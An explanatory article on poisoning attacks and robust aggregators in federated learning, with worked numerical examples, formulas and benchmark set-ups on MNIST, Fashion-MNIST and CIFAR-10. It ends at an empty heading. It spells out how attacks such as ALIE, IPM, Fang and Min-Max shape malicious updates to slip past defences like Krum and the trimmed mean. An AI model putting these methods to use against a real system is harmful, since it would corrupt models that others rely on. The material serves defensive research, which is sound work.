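# Benchmarking poisoning attacks and robust aggregators in federated learning on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10

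## What happens in one federated learning poisoning experiment?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without collecting that data. A central server sends each client the current model, and the client trains it on its own data and sends back only the change to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to collect. Google now uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

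The server never sees the clients' data, so it has no direct way to check whether a client's contribution is honest. A client carries out a poisoning attack when it sends a contribution meant to damage the model. To defend against this, researchers design robust aggregators, which are rules that combine the contributions and tolerate some bad ones. They test attacks and aggregators against each other in simulation, mostly by training image classifiers on the small public datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A published table of these tests may hold hundreds of accuracy figures, each from at least one model trained from start to finish while an attacker controlled some of the clients.

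### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps, and a poisoning experiment interferes with the third.

1. The server selects the clients that will take part.
2. It sends them the current model.
3. Each client computes an update, a long vector of proposed changes to the model's parameters. Honest clients send theirs as computed. Malicious clients send something else.
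4. The server combines all the updates with its aggregator.
5. The server applies the combined update to the model, and the next round begins from there.

Let $w^t$ stand for the model's parameters in round $t$, $u_i$ for the update from client $i$, $A$ for the aggregator and $\eta$ for the server's learning rate, which scales the step. The last two steps are then

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \eta \, A(u_1, \dots, u_n).$$

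The simplest aggregator, the mean, offers no protection against poisoning. One malicious client among $n$ that knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector $v$ by sending $n v$ minus the sum of the others. A client that doesn't know the other updates can still dominate the average by sending a large enough vector. Robust aggregators replace the mean with a statistic that extreme updates affect less, such as a separate median for each parameter.

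Honest clients compute their updates differently under the two standard training procedures, FedSGD and FedAvg. In FedSGD, the client computes one gradient, the direction in which the current model's error on the client's data grows fastest. The update $u_i$ is this gradient with its sign reversed, so the server moves the model a step in the opposite direction. In FedAvg, the client takes many such steps itself. It starts from $w^t$ and adjusts its copy of the model after each batch of $B$ examples, until it has gone through its data $E$ times. If it ends with the parameters $w_i$, its update is $u_i = w_i - w^t$. With $\eta = 1$ and the mean as aggregator, the new shared model is the average of the clients' models. McMahan and colleagues weight that average by how much data each client holds, but many poisoning experiments give every client equal weight.

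FedAvg needs far fewer rounds than FedSGD. Under FedAvg, a client with 600 images, batches of 10 and five passes over its data takes 300 steps per round. With these settings, McMahan and colleagues reached 99% accuracy on MNIST in 20 rounds, while FedSGD took 626. They split the images at random among 100 clients and used a tenth of the clients in each round. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used FedSGD. They count this as a pitfall because slow convergence gives the attack more time to push the model off course.

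The names are not always used consistently, though. McMahan's clients sent back their whole local model, while Khan and colleagues define the FedAvg update as a difference, as above. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, call the version with differences FedOpt, and they found papers that report using FedAvg but use FedOpt with a server learning rate of 1. The two give the same model under plain averaging, but may not under an aggregator that uses the length or angle of the vectors, because whole models that started from the same point are much more alike than the changes made to them.

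### What the attacker changes, wants and knows

The attacker controls $f$ of the $n$ clients. In model poisoning, it writes their updates directly and can send any vector. Older work on distributed computing calls a participant that can send arbitrary values "Byzantine", and many papers on the subject still use the word in their titles. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data on its own clients and lets normal training run. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a malicious participant cannot tamper with anyone else's data, its own training procedure or the server's aggregation. The usual example of data poisoning is label flipping. In *STAR-FL* (2026), a defence paper, malicious clients relabel sandals as sneakers in Fashion-MNIST and dogs as horses in CIFAR-10.

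Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since false labels reach the server only as an altered update. They conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but knew of no formal result showing this. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, so it is a fairly mild test of an aggregator.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy on all inputs, so test accuracy alone measures its success. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives the same answer to everything scores 10%, so a table entry near 10 usually means that training has collapsed. A backdoor attack tries to keep ordinary accuracy intact while making the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch added to the image. It is measured by both ordinary test accuracy and the attack success rate, the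 share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The flipped-sandals attack falls between these two types because it targets one class but uses no trigger.

Then there is the question of what the attacker knows. It can be sure of the current model, because the server sends it to every participant, malicious ones included. The rest is an assumption that the experimenter makes. The paper that introduced the Fang attack, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), sets out two dimensions:

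- **The aggregator.** The attacker may know which rule the server uses, for instance because the provider published it to win trust. Otherwise it guesses a rule, designs its updates against that one and hopes that they also work against the real one.
- **The other clients.** With full knowledge the attacker sees the data and local models of every honest client. With partial knowledge it sees only those of the clients it controls.

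According to the same paper, which uses full knowledge to estimate an upper bound on the damage, that assumption is rarely realistic when the data sit on many separate devices. Full knowledge is easy to simulate because the honest updates are already in memory when the attack code runs. Khan and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows both the aggregator and every honest gradient. This is sensible for stress-testing a defence, but a poor way to estimate what an outsider with a few hijacked phones could do.

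Some attacks require no knowledge of the other clients. For example, a malicious client can send random noise or its own gradient with the sign reversed. Experiments also differ in whether malicious clients coordinate. Many attacks assume they do, but *XFED* (2026) presents a model poisoning attack without collusion.

### The images and the imaginary clients

All three datasets ask the model to sort small images into ten classes.

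| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing, shoes and bags, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, recommend their handwritten digits to people who want to try out methods without much data preparation, and the set became the field's default first test. By 2017 the best models classified more than 99.7% of it correctly. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, therefore built a harder replacement from the online retailer Zalando's product photographs. It has the same format and number of images, so researchers can switch to it by changing only the download address. The same off-the-shelf support vector machine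 scored 97.3% on the digits and 89.7% on the clothes. CIFAR-10 is harder still, because its images have three colour channels and hold 3,072 numbers each, against 784 for a digit, and because some of its classes are similar. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists both cat and dog, and both automobile and truck.

The experimenter has to create the clients by dividing the training images among them, because none of these datasets came from federated clients. How the images are divided is one of the experiment's settings. In an IID (independent and identically distributed) split, every client's data follow the same distribution. McMahan and colleagues made one by shuffling MNIST and giving 600 images to each of 100 clients. For a non-IID split, which they called "pathological", they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients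 had images of only two digits.

Later work more often uses a Dirichlet split, which draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven the mixes are. When it is large, all clients have similar mixes, and when it is small, a client may hold almost only one class. Zhang and colleagues use 0.5. Another common scheme comes from the Fang attack paper. Uneven data make honest updates differ more, so a malicious update is harder to detect. Even so, about half of the papers in Khan and colleagues' survey used IID data.

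The number of clients and how often they take part also matter. Cross-silo federated learning joins typically 2 to 100 institutions, which can all take part in every round. Cross-device federated learning draws on phones or similar devices, up to ten billion of them by Avent and colleagues' estimate, and selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, so a given device may take part only once. Only 24% of the surveyed defence papers tested the cross-device setting. A typical simulation has 20 to 100 clients, all present in every round, which makes it cross-silo even when the paper's introduction describes federated learning on phones.

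### From one run to a table

After settling these choices, an experimenter can train one model and measure its final accuracy. A benchmark repeats this over a grid of attacks, aggregators, datasets, malicious-client fractions $f/n$, data splits and seeds. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the model's starting parameters, the order of the batches and any noise the attack draws. Running the same configuration with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

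Zhang and colleagues combined 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training procedures and two data splits, which makes 2,040 settings. This total doesn't count different random seeds or different malicious-client fractions, which they varied separately for a few selected attacks and defences. Testing every setting with three fractions and five seeds would have taken 30,600 training runs. Nearly every published table covers only a subset of the possible settings, chosen by its authors.

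Each cell in such a table is the outcome of one configuration. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that Krum, an aggregator that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, is effective against the PoisonedFL attack on CIFAR-10 but collapses under the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks on Fashion-MNIST. Neither result describes Krum in general, and because both the attack and the dataset changed, the comparison can't show which one made the difference.

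Some tables report averages over many cells, which need even more care. In Zhang and colleagues' results for MNIST under FedSGD, accuracy under the Min-Max attack, averaged over defences, is 87.2% with the IID split and 27.6% with the Dirichlet split. Either number alone would give a reader the wrong idea of the attack. Some defences also ran with a lower learning rate on non-IID data, so the split is not always the only thing that changed.

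Much of what a reader needs stands outside the table, in the description of the set-up. Khan and colleagues give theirs in unusual detail:

| Setting | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | small convolutional network | small convolutional network | ResNet-20 |
| Clients (malicious) | 100 (20) | 100 (20) | 100 (20) |
| Procedure | FedSGD | FedSGD | FedAvg, 2 local passes |
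| Rounds | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.01 on clients, 1 on server |

The columns differ in more than the dataset. The attacker has 2,000 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, and the network and training procedure are also different. If a defence did worse in one column than in another, the images would be only one of several possible reasons. *STAR-FL* likewise trains for 30 rounds with five local passes on Fashion-MNIST and for 100 rounds with two local passes on CIFAR-10.

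Even the test set can vary. Khan and colleagues pool all the images and split each client's share 10:1:1 into training, test and validation data, so CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 test images instead of the standard 10,000.

Readers also need to know what the attacker knew, whether the aggregator received the true value of $f$, how many seeds were run, and whether the reported accuracy comes from the last round or the best one. McMahan and colleagues plotted the best accuracy reached so far, which was reasonable because they were counting rounds to a target. Under attack, the same kind of plot would not show that a model learned well for 50 rounds and then lost its accuracy.

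Finally, the reader needs the accuracy of the same set-up without an attack. For CIFAR-10 under FedSGD, Zhang and colleagues report a no-attack accuracy, averaged over defences, of 74.7% with the IID split and 63.0% with the Dirichlet split. An accuracy of 60% under attack would therefore be a serious loss with the IID split but a small one with the Dirichlet split.

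## How do the usual attacks and robust aggregators work?

An aggregator takes $n$ vectors and returns one. Ten clients and a single coordinate of their updates are enough to show how the common rules differ. Suppose eight honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0, and two malicious clients both send −10. A good aggregator should return something close to 1.0. The mean,

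$$\text{Mean}(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

gives (8 − 20)/10 = −1.2, so the server moves this parameter the wrong way. Unequal weights would not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can dictate the result of any weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight.

### Median and trimmed mean

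The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately and takes the middle of the values that clients sent for it:

$$\text{Median}(u_1,\dots,u_n)_j = \text{median}(u_{1,j},\dots,u_{n,j}).$$

In order, the ten values are −10, −10, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3. The fifth and sixth are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. The two low values shift the middle by one place, and would do the same if they were both −1,000.

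The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. It removes the $k$ smallest and $k$ largest values and averages the rest. If $u_{(1),j} \le \dots \le u_{(n),j}$ are the sorted values, then

$$\text{TrimmedMean}(u_1,\dots,u_n)_j = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} u_{(i),j}.$$

With $k = 2$, the trimmed mean drops the two lowest values, both −10, and the two highest, the honest 1.2 and 1.3. The remaining six values add up to 5.5, so their mean is 0.917. Both malicious values are gone, but the result is still too low because the trimmed mean also removed the two highest honest values. The server has to choose $k$, which should be at least the number of malicious clients.

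Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules for clients whose data all come from one distribution. For the median they also assumed that the gradients have bounded variance and bounded skewness. Skewness matters because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean even when every client is honest. They showed, too, that there is a limit to what any aggregator can achieve. If each client holds $N$ examples, the error in the learned parameters is at least of the order

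$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}},$$

at least for strongly convex problems, which have a single well-defined minimum. Adding clients shrinks the second term. The first stays where it is if the malicious-client fraction stays the same, and only more data per client reduces it.

In papers, "trimmed mean" can also mean a rule that keeps the values nearest the median instead of cutting equal numbers from both ends. One such rule, mean around median, keeps the nearest $n-f$ values. In this example, it would keep the eight honest values and return 1.0, not 0.917.

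### Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median

Krum treats each update as a point and returns the one with the closest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues first ruled out a simpler rule, returning the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, because two colluding clients can beat it. One sends an extreme value, which drags the average of all the updates towards it, and the other sends exactly that average. No point has a smaller total squared distance to the updates than their average, so the server selects the second client's update. In the example, if one malicious client sent −100, the other could send about −10.2 and the server would adopt it.

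Krum prevents this by leaving distant updates out of each score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2, \qquad \text{Krum}(u_1,\dots,u_n) = u_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\min_i s(i),$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to $u_i$. With ten clients and $f = 2$, each score adds up six squared distances. For a client that sent 1.0, the six nearest values are the other 1.0, then 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2, and finally either 0.7 or 1.3. The score is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.19. The clients at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.20. Each −10 has one identical neighbour and five very distant ones, so it scores about 592. Krum returns 1.0, the best possible answer.

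Its theoretical guarantee has strict conditions, though. Blanchard and colleagues assumed IID honest gradients whose typical distance from the true gradient is small compared with that gradient's length. For $n = 10$ and $f = 2$, their formula requires the distance to be less than a sixth of the length. The honest values in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.2 around a mean of 1.0, so even this simple example falls outside the guarantee. The condition also gets harder to meet as training converges, because the gradient shrinks while the noise from sampling batches remains, although larger batches reduce that noise.

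Krum discards nearly everything the clients computed. Multi-Krum keeps more by averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 8$, it drops both −10s and returns 1.0. Some papers instead define Multi-Krum as a procedure that picks an update with Krum, removes it from the pool, repeats this on the rest, and averages the picks at the end.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyse variants of Krum that ignore the $f$ most distant updates when scoring, whereas the original ignores $f+1$. With ten clients and $f=2$, the variants score each update using its seven nearest neighbours instead of six.

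In high dimensions, distance-based rules can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary by 0.2 in each of them. A typical honest update lies about 0.2 × √1,000,000 = 200 from the average. A malicious client could match the average in every parameter but one, change that one by 200, and be no farther from the average than a typical honest client. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced the aggregator Bulyan to fix this weakness.

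Bulyan therefore combines the two approaches. It uses Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates, then averages the $n-4f$ selected values nearest the median in each coordinate. The large coordinate might pass the first stage but not the second. Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ clients, so the ten-client example is one client short. With eleven, it would select seven updates and average three values per coordinate. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version that selects $n-2f-2$ updates and averages $n-4f-2$ values. With eleven clients, this version would select five updates and use only one value per coordinate.

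The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates:

$$\text{GeoMedian}(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - u_i \rVert.$$

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a client pulls on it harder the farther away it is. Without the square, each client pulls with the same strength at any distance. On a single coordinate the geometric median is just the ordinary median. In more dimensions it has no simple formula, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019), which introduced this aggregator to federated learning as RFA, approximates it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. Each step takes a weighted average of the updates, in which a client's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate:

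$$v \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \beta_i u_i}{\sum_i \beta_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{1}{\max(\varepsilon, \lVert v - u_i \rVert)}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The number of steps is also a setting. *FedSECA* (2024), a defence paper that uses RFA for comparison, runs three. In the example, three steps from the mean of −1.2 give 0.34, 0.79 and 0.82, while the median is 0.95. An example with one coordinate is a hard case for this algorithm, which slows down when it passes close to a client's value, here 0.8. Even so, RFA results in a table come from the approximation that the experimenter ran, which may differ from the exact geometric median.

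### Clipping, trusted data and outlier scores

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps every client but limits how far each can pull. The server starts from a centre $v$, normally the previous round's aggregate, and shortens any update that lies more than $\tau$ away from it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

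If last round's aggregate was 1.0 and $\tau = 0.5$, each −10 counts as 0.5, and the result is 0.9. Two clients out of ten can move the result by at most 0.1 per step, however large their updates. The method depends on a good centre and a suitable $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues explain that it uses the past because some attacks apply a small push in the same direction every round, and a rule that uses only the current round can miss the accumulated effect. Centred clipping also assumes that clients send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, because it varies less than a single gradient.

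*FLTrust* (2020) gives the server training data of its own. The server collects a small clean "root dataset" of around 100 examples and computes an update $u_0$ from it every round, just as a client would. Each client then gets a trust score, the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

$$T_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle u_i, u_0\rangle}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert}\right), \qquad \text{FLTrust}(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i.$$

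The score removes updates that point away from the server's own. The rescaling gives the rest the same length, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge vector. It also lengthens short updates, on the reasoning that they more often come from honest clients. The rule needs many coordinates to be useful. With only one, it drops −10 for having the wrong sign, rescales all the honest values to the server's own value and returns that value.

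FLTrust doesn't require an honest majority, but it does require a clean root dataset that resembles the clients' data. Its theory assumes that the root dataset and all the clients' data come from the same distribution, though according to the FLTrust paper, they may differ somewhat in practice. The paper suggests that a company could collect such data from its staff, as Google might by asking employees to type on Gboard. *XFED* objects that a server holding training data violates a basic principle of federated learning. That seems too strict for a hundred examples labelled by paid staff, though it may well apply where the only representative data are private. If FLTrust outperforms the other aggregators in a table, this is partly because the root dataset gives it information they lack.

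Divide-and-conquer (DnC) looks for the direction in which the updates differ most. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, reasoned that malicious updates do serious damage only if they deviate strongly from the honest ones along some direction, and that this should make them visible. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a random subset of the coordinates, since the next steps would be too expensive on all of them.
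2. Subtract the average $\mu$ of the updates, and find the direction $v$ along which they vary most (the top singular vector).
3. Give each update the outlier score $\langle u_i - \mu, v\rangle^2$.
4. Discard the $c \cdot f$ updates with the highest scores, where $c$ is a setting.
5. Repeat with other random subsets, and average the updates that survived every time.

With $c = 1$, DnC discards both −10 values in the example and returns 1.0. Its guarantee requires IID data, and the server must supply $f$, as it does for Krum and Bulyan.

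Tables sometimes pair an aggregator with a preparatory step, which *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for these experiments, calls pre-aggregation. Bucketing averages small random groups of updates and passes the group averages to the aggregator. Nearest neighbour mixing replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. Both make honest updates more alike, which helps when the data are non-IID and an aggregator might otherwise treat an unusual honest client as an attacker.

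### Attacks that ignore the other clients

The simplest attack sends Gaussian noise. Each malicious client draws its update at random,

$$u_{\text{mal}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

and a larger $\sigma$ makes the attack stronger but also easier to spot. In sign flipping, the client computes its honest update $u_i$ and sends it in reverse, perhaps enlarged:

$$u_{\text{mal}} = -\lambda u_i, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

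Label flipping poisons the training data instead of the update. Zhang and colleagues list three versions. The first replaces each label with a random one, the second swaps label $l$ for $L-1-l$, where $L$ is the number of classes, and the third relabels images as one chosen class. Under the swap, a client with MNIST images trains on zeros labelled as nines and ones labelled as eights. Only the first two versions resemble an untargeted attack, but Zhang and colleagues tested the third. Two papers that report results for label flipping may therefore have run different experiments.

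Backdoor attacks in the same benchmarks also usually start with altered data, and some then enlarge the resulting update. In model replacement, the malicious client multiplies its update by about $n/\eta$, which cancels the averaging and replaces the shared model with its own backdoored one. The direct defense against this scaling is norm clipping, which shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a fixed limit.

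### Attacks that imitate honest updates

More effective attacks use the honest updates, or an estimate of them, to decide what to send. Inner product manipulation (IPM) sends the honest mean in reverse:

$$u_{\text{mal}} = -\varepsilon\,\bar{u}, \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} u_i.$$

The two clients sending −10 in the example are running this attack with $\varepsilon = 10$. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced it to show a limitation of earlier proofs, which had shown that a robust aggregate stays within some distance of the true gradient. But training needs the two to point in roughly the same direction, so their inner product must not be negative. When the gradient is small, an aggregate can be close to it and still point the wrong way.

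A five-client example in the paper shows this happening to the median. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. According to Xie and colleagues, a large $\varepsilon$ works against the median because it puts all the malicious values beyond the honest ones, while a small $\varepsilon$ works against Krum because it keeps the malicious updates close enough to the honest ones to be selected. IPM is therefore a family of attacks, and a result for one $\varepsilon$ may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues also write the formula with the sum of the honest gradients instead of the mean, which with eight honest clients would make the malicious update eight times as large for the same $\varepsilon$.

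A Little Is Enough (ALIE, or LIE in some papers) makes a much smaller change. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, noticed that existing defences expected malicious values to be far from the honest mean. In their attack, every malicious client shifts each coordinate by the same modest number of standard deviations:

$$u_{\text{mal},j} = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j.$$

The shift can also go upwards. If the data are IID and each coordinate is roughly normally distributed, the attacker can estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ from its own clients' data alone.

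The attacker chooses $z$ so that its value is likely to become the median. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious, so the attacker needs two honest clients with values farther out than its own to reach a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues take the largest $z$ for which the standard normal distribution function is below (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, which is 1.75. Zhang and colleagues count only the honest clients, so their threshold is 24/26 and $z$ is about 1.43.

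The difference matters more with few attackers. For two malicious clients in ten, the older formula gives $z \approx 0.25$, so both would send about 0.95. Krum then selects one of the malicious updates, because its score of 0.0525 is lower than the 0.065 for 1.0. An error of 0.05 in one coordinate is minor, but the attack relies on making such errors in many parameters, round after round. The newer formula gives $z = 0$, so the malicious clients would send exactly the honest mean and the attack would do nothing. González and colleagues don't fix the strength in their versions, Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM. Instead, the attacker tries a range of strengths each round and uses the one that moves the aggregate farthest from the honest mean.

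The Fang attack, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, solves an optimisation problem tailored to a particular aggregator. It tries to push the aggregate as far as possible against the direction in which it would have moved without an attack. Against Krum, all malicious clients shift every parameter by the same amount in the harmful direction, and the attacker halves the shift until Krum selects one of their updates. In the example, shifts of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 give malicious values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.85, and the attacker stops at 0.85, the first value that Krum accepts. A separate version, often called the Trim attack, targets the trimmed mean and the median.

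Shejwalkar and Houmansadr criticised this search for stopping at the first shift that works, and replaced it with one that closes in on the largest. They start from the honest mean $\bar{u}$ and move away from it in a fixed harmful direction $p$:

$$u_{\text{mal}} = \bar{u} + \gamma p,$$

with $\gamma$ as large as possible. If the attacker knows the aggregator, it can test each $\gamma$ against that rule. Min-Max and Min-Sum are for an attacker that doesn't. They rely instead on the idea that most aggregators will tolerate an update that is no more of an outlier than the honest ones. In Min-Max, the malicious update's distance from any honest update must not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates:

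$$\max_i \lVert u_{\text{mal}} - u_i\rVert \le \max_{i,j}\lVert u_i - u_j\rVert.$$

In Min-Sum, its total squared distance from the honest updates must not exceed that of the most remote honest update:

$$\sum_i \lVert u_{\text{mal}} - u_i\rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2.$$

The Min-Sum condition can be simplified because the total squared distance from any point to the honest updates is a constant plus $n-f$ times the point's squared distance from their mean. Min-Sum therefore lets the malicious update lie as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest update, but no farther. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that Min-Max usually allows a larger shift, which makes it more effective against rules that average many updates, but that Min-Sum's smaller shifts get past Krum and Bulyan more often.

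The direction $p$ can be the reversed honest mean, its reversed signs, or the negative standard deviation of each coordinate. This choice can determine whether the attack works. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack tailored to Krum on MNIST, reversed signs lowered accuracy by 24.1 points, while the reversed mean raised it by 4.7 points.

Some papers call the Fang attack Stat-Opt, and call Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks Dyn-Opt. In all of these attacks, the malicious clients send the same or nearly the same update, which requires coordination. In *XFED*, each malicious client instead shifts its own honest update in a harmful direction, and uses the shared models it has received so far to decide how far to shift it.

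### The same ten clients under a subtler attack

In the example, Min-Max and Min-Sum both give a malicious value of 0.7. The largest distance between two honest clients is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so under Min-Max the malicious clients can go 0.6 below the highest honest value, to 0.7. Under Min-Sum they can be as far from the mean as the farthest honest client, which is 0.3 away, so they can also go down to 0.7. Suppose both malicious clients send 0.7 instead of −10.

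The mean becomes (8 + 1.4)/10 = 0.94. The sorted values are now 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3. The fifth and sixth are still 0.9 and 1.0, so the median stays at 0.95. The trimmed mean removes two of the 0.7s along with 1.2 and 1.3. This leaves the same six numbers as before, so it stays at 0.917.

Krum now returns 0.8. The client at 0.8 has three neighbours at 0.7, which each add 0.01 to its score, one at 0.9, which adds 0.01, and two at 1.0, which each add 0.04, for a total of 0.12. The client at 0.9 scores 0.15, those at 1.0 still score 0.19, and those at 0.7 score 0.23. Krum did not select a malicious client, but the two malicious updates at the lower end of the group made an unrepresentative honest client look central. The result is even farther from 1.0 than the 0.85 of the Fang attack, in which the attacker requires its own update to be selected.

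| Aggregator | Both send −10 | Both send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.2 | 0.94 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, two cut at each end | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Multi-Krum, average of eight | 1.0 | 0.863 |
| Centred clipping, centre 1.0, τ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| DnC, two discarded | 1.0 | 0.863 |

Krum goes from joint best in the first column to worst in the second. The median does best in the second column, followed by the mean, which failed completely against −10, and centred clipping, which matches the mean because it has nothing to clip. Multi-Krum and DnC both discard the honest 1.2 and 1.3 and keep the two malicious updates. A ranking based on either column would be wrong for the other, so aggregators can only be ranked relative to a particular attack. Small differences in definition also matter, since the Krum variant with seven neighbours would return 0.9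 instead of 0.8 in the second column.

The harm from an error of 0.2 depends on the stage of training. Late in training, the gradient may have shrunk while the clients still disagree as much as before. Subtracting 0.9 from every value in the second column's scenario represents this case. The honest mean is then 0.1 and the malicious clients send −0.2, which is IPM with $\varepsilon = 2$. The mean, median and trimmed mean return 0.04, 0.05 and 0.017, all still positive, but Krum returns −0.1, which moves the parameter the wrong way.

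Such reversals also occur in full training runs. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained the AlexNet network on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients that had access to the honest updates. Without an attack, accuracy was 53.5% with Krum and 67.7% with the trimmed mean. ALIE lowered Krum's accuracy by 9.9 points and the trimmed mean's by 22.8, while the Fang attack lowered Krum's by 21.8 points and the trimmed mean's by 15.8. Despite its smaller drop under ALIE, Krum still finished slightly below the trimmed mean, at 43.6% against 44.9%.

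## What does the malicious-client fraction mean, and which values make sense?

In those AlexNet runs, 20% of the clients were malicious, and many later experiments use the same figure. Two experiments with the same malicious fraction, $f/n$, may still differ in how many malicious clients take part in a given round, what the server knows about them, and whether they replace honest clients or are added to them. The fraction is therefore an incomplete measure of how demanding a test was, although readers tend to judge by it.

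### The 20% convention

Researchers who choose 20% usually do so because earlier papers did. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the figure from previous work for its attack on a variant of federated learning in which clients send rankings of the network's connections. *XFED* also uses 20% by default, and cites earlier papers for the claim that a successful attack typically has to compromise about that share of clients.

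Keeping the malicious-client fraction at 20% makes sense because it makes new results easier to compare with old ones. But attacks can work with a smaller fraction. On MNIST, the *XFED* attack broke five defences with 5% of the clients, while the older attacks needed 20% for a similar effect. The convention also doesn't show that an attacker could control a fifth of the clients in a deployed system.

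Other studies chose different fractions. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares several kinds of malicious client at four fractions. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) tests a system that hides individual updates from the server, and includes runs with no attacker. *DMPA* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of with a server.

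| Study | Main results | Sweep |
|---|---|---|
| *XFED* | 20% | 1% to 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 48% with FedSGD, 20% with FedOpt | 10%, 20%, 48% |
| Feng and colleagues | 40% | 10% to 60% |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | the whole sweep | 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% |
| Mai and colleagues | the whole sweep | 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% |

### Where the guarantees end

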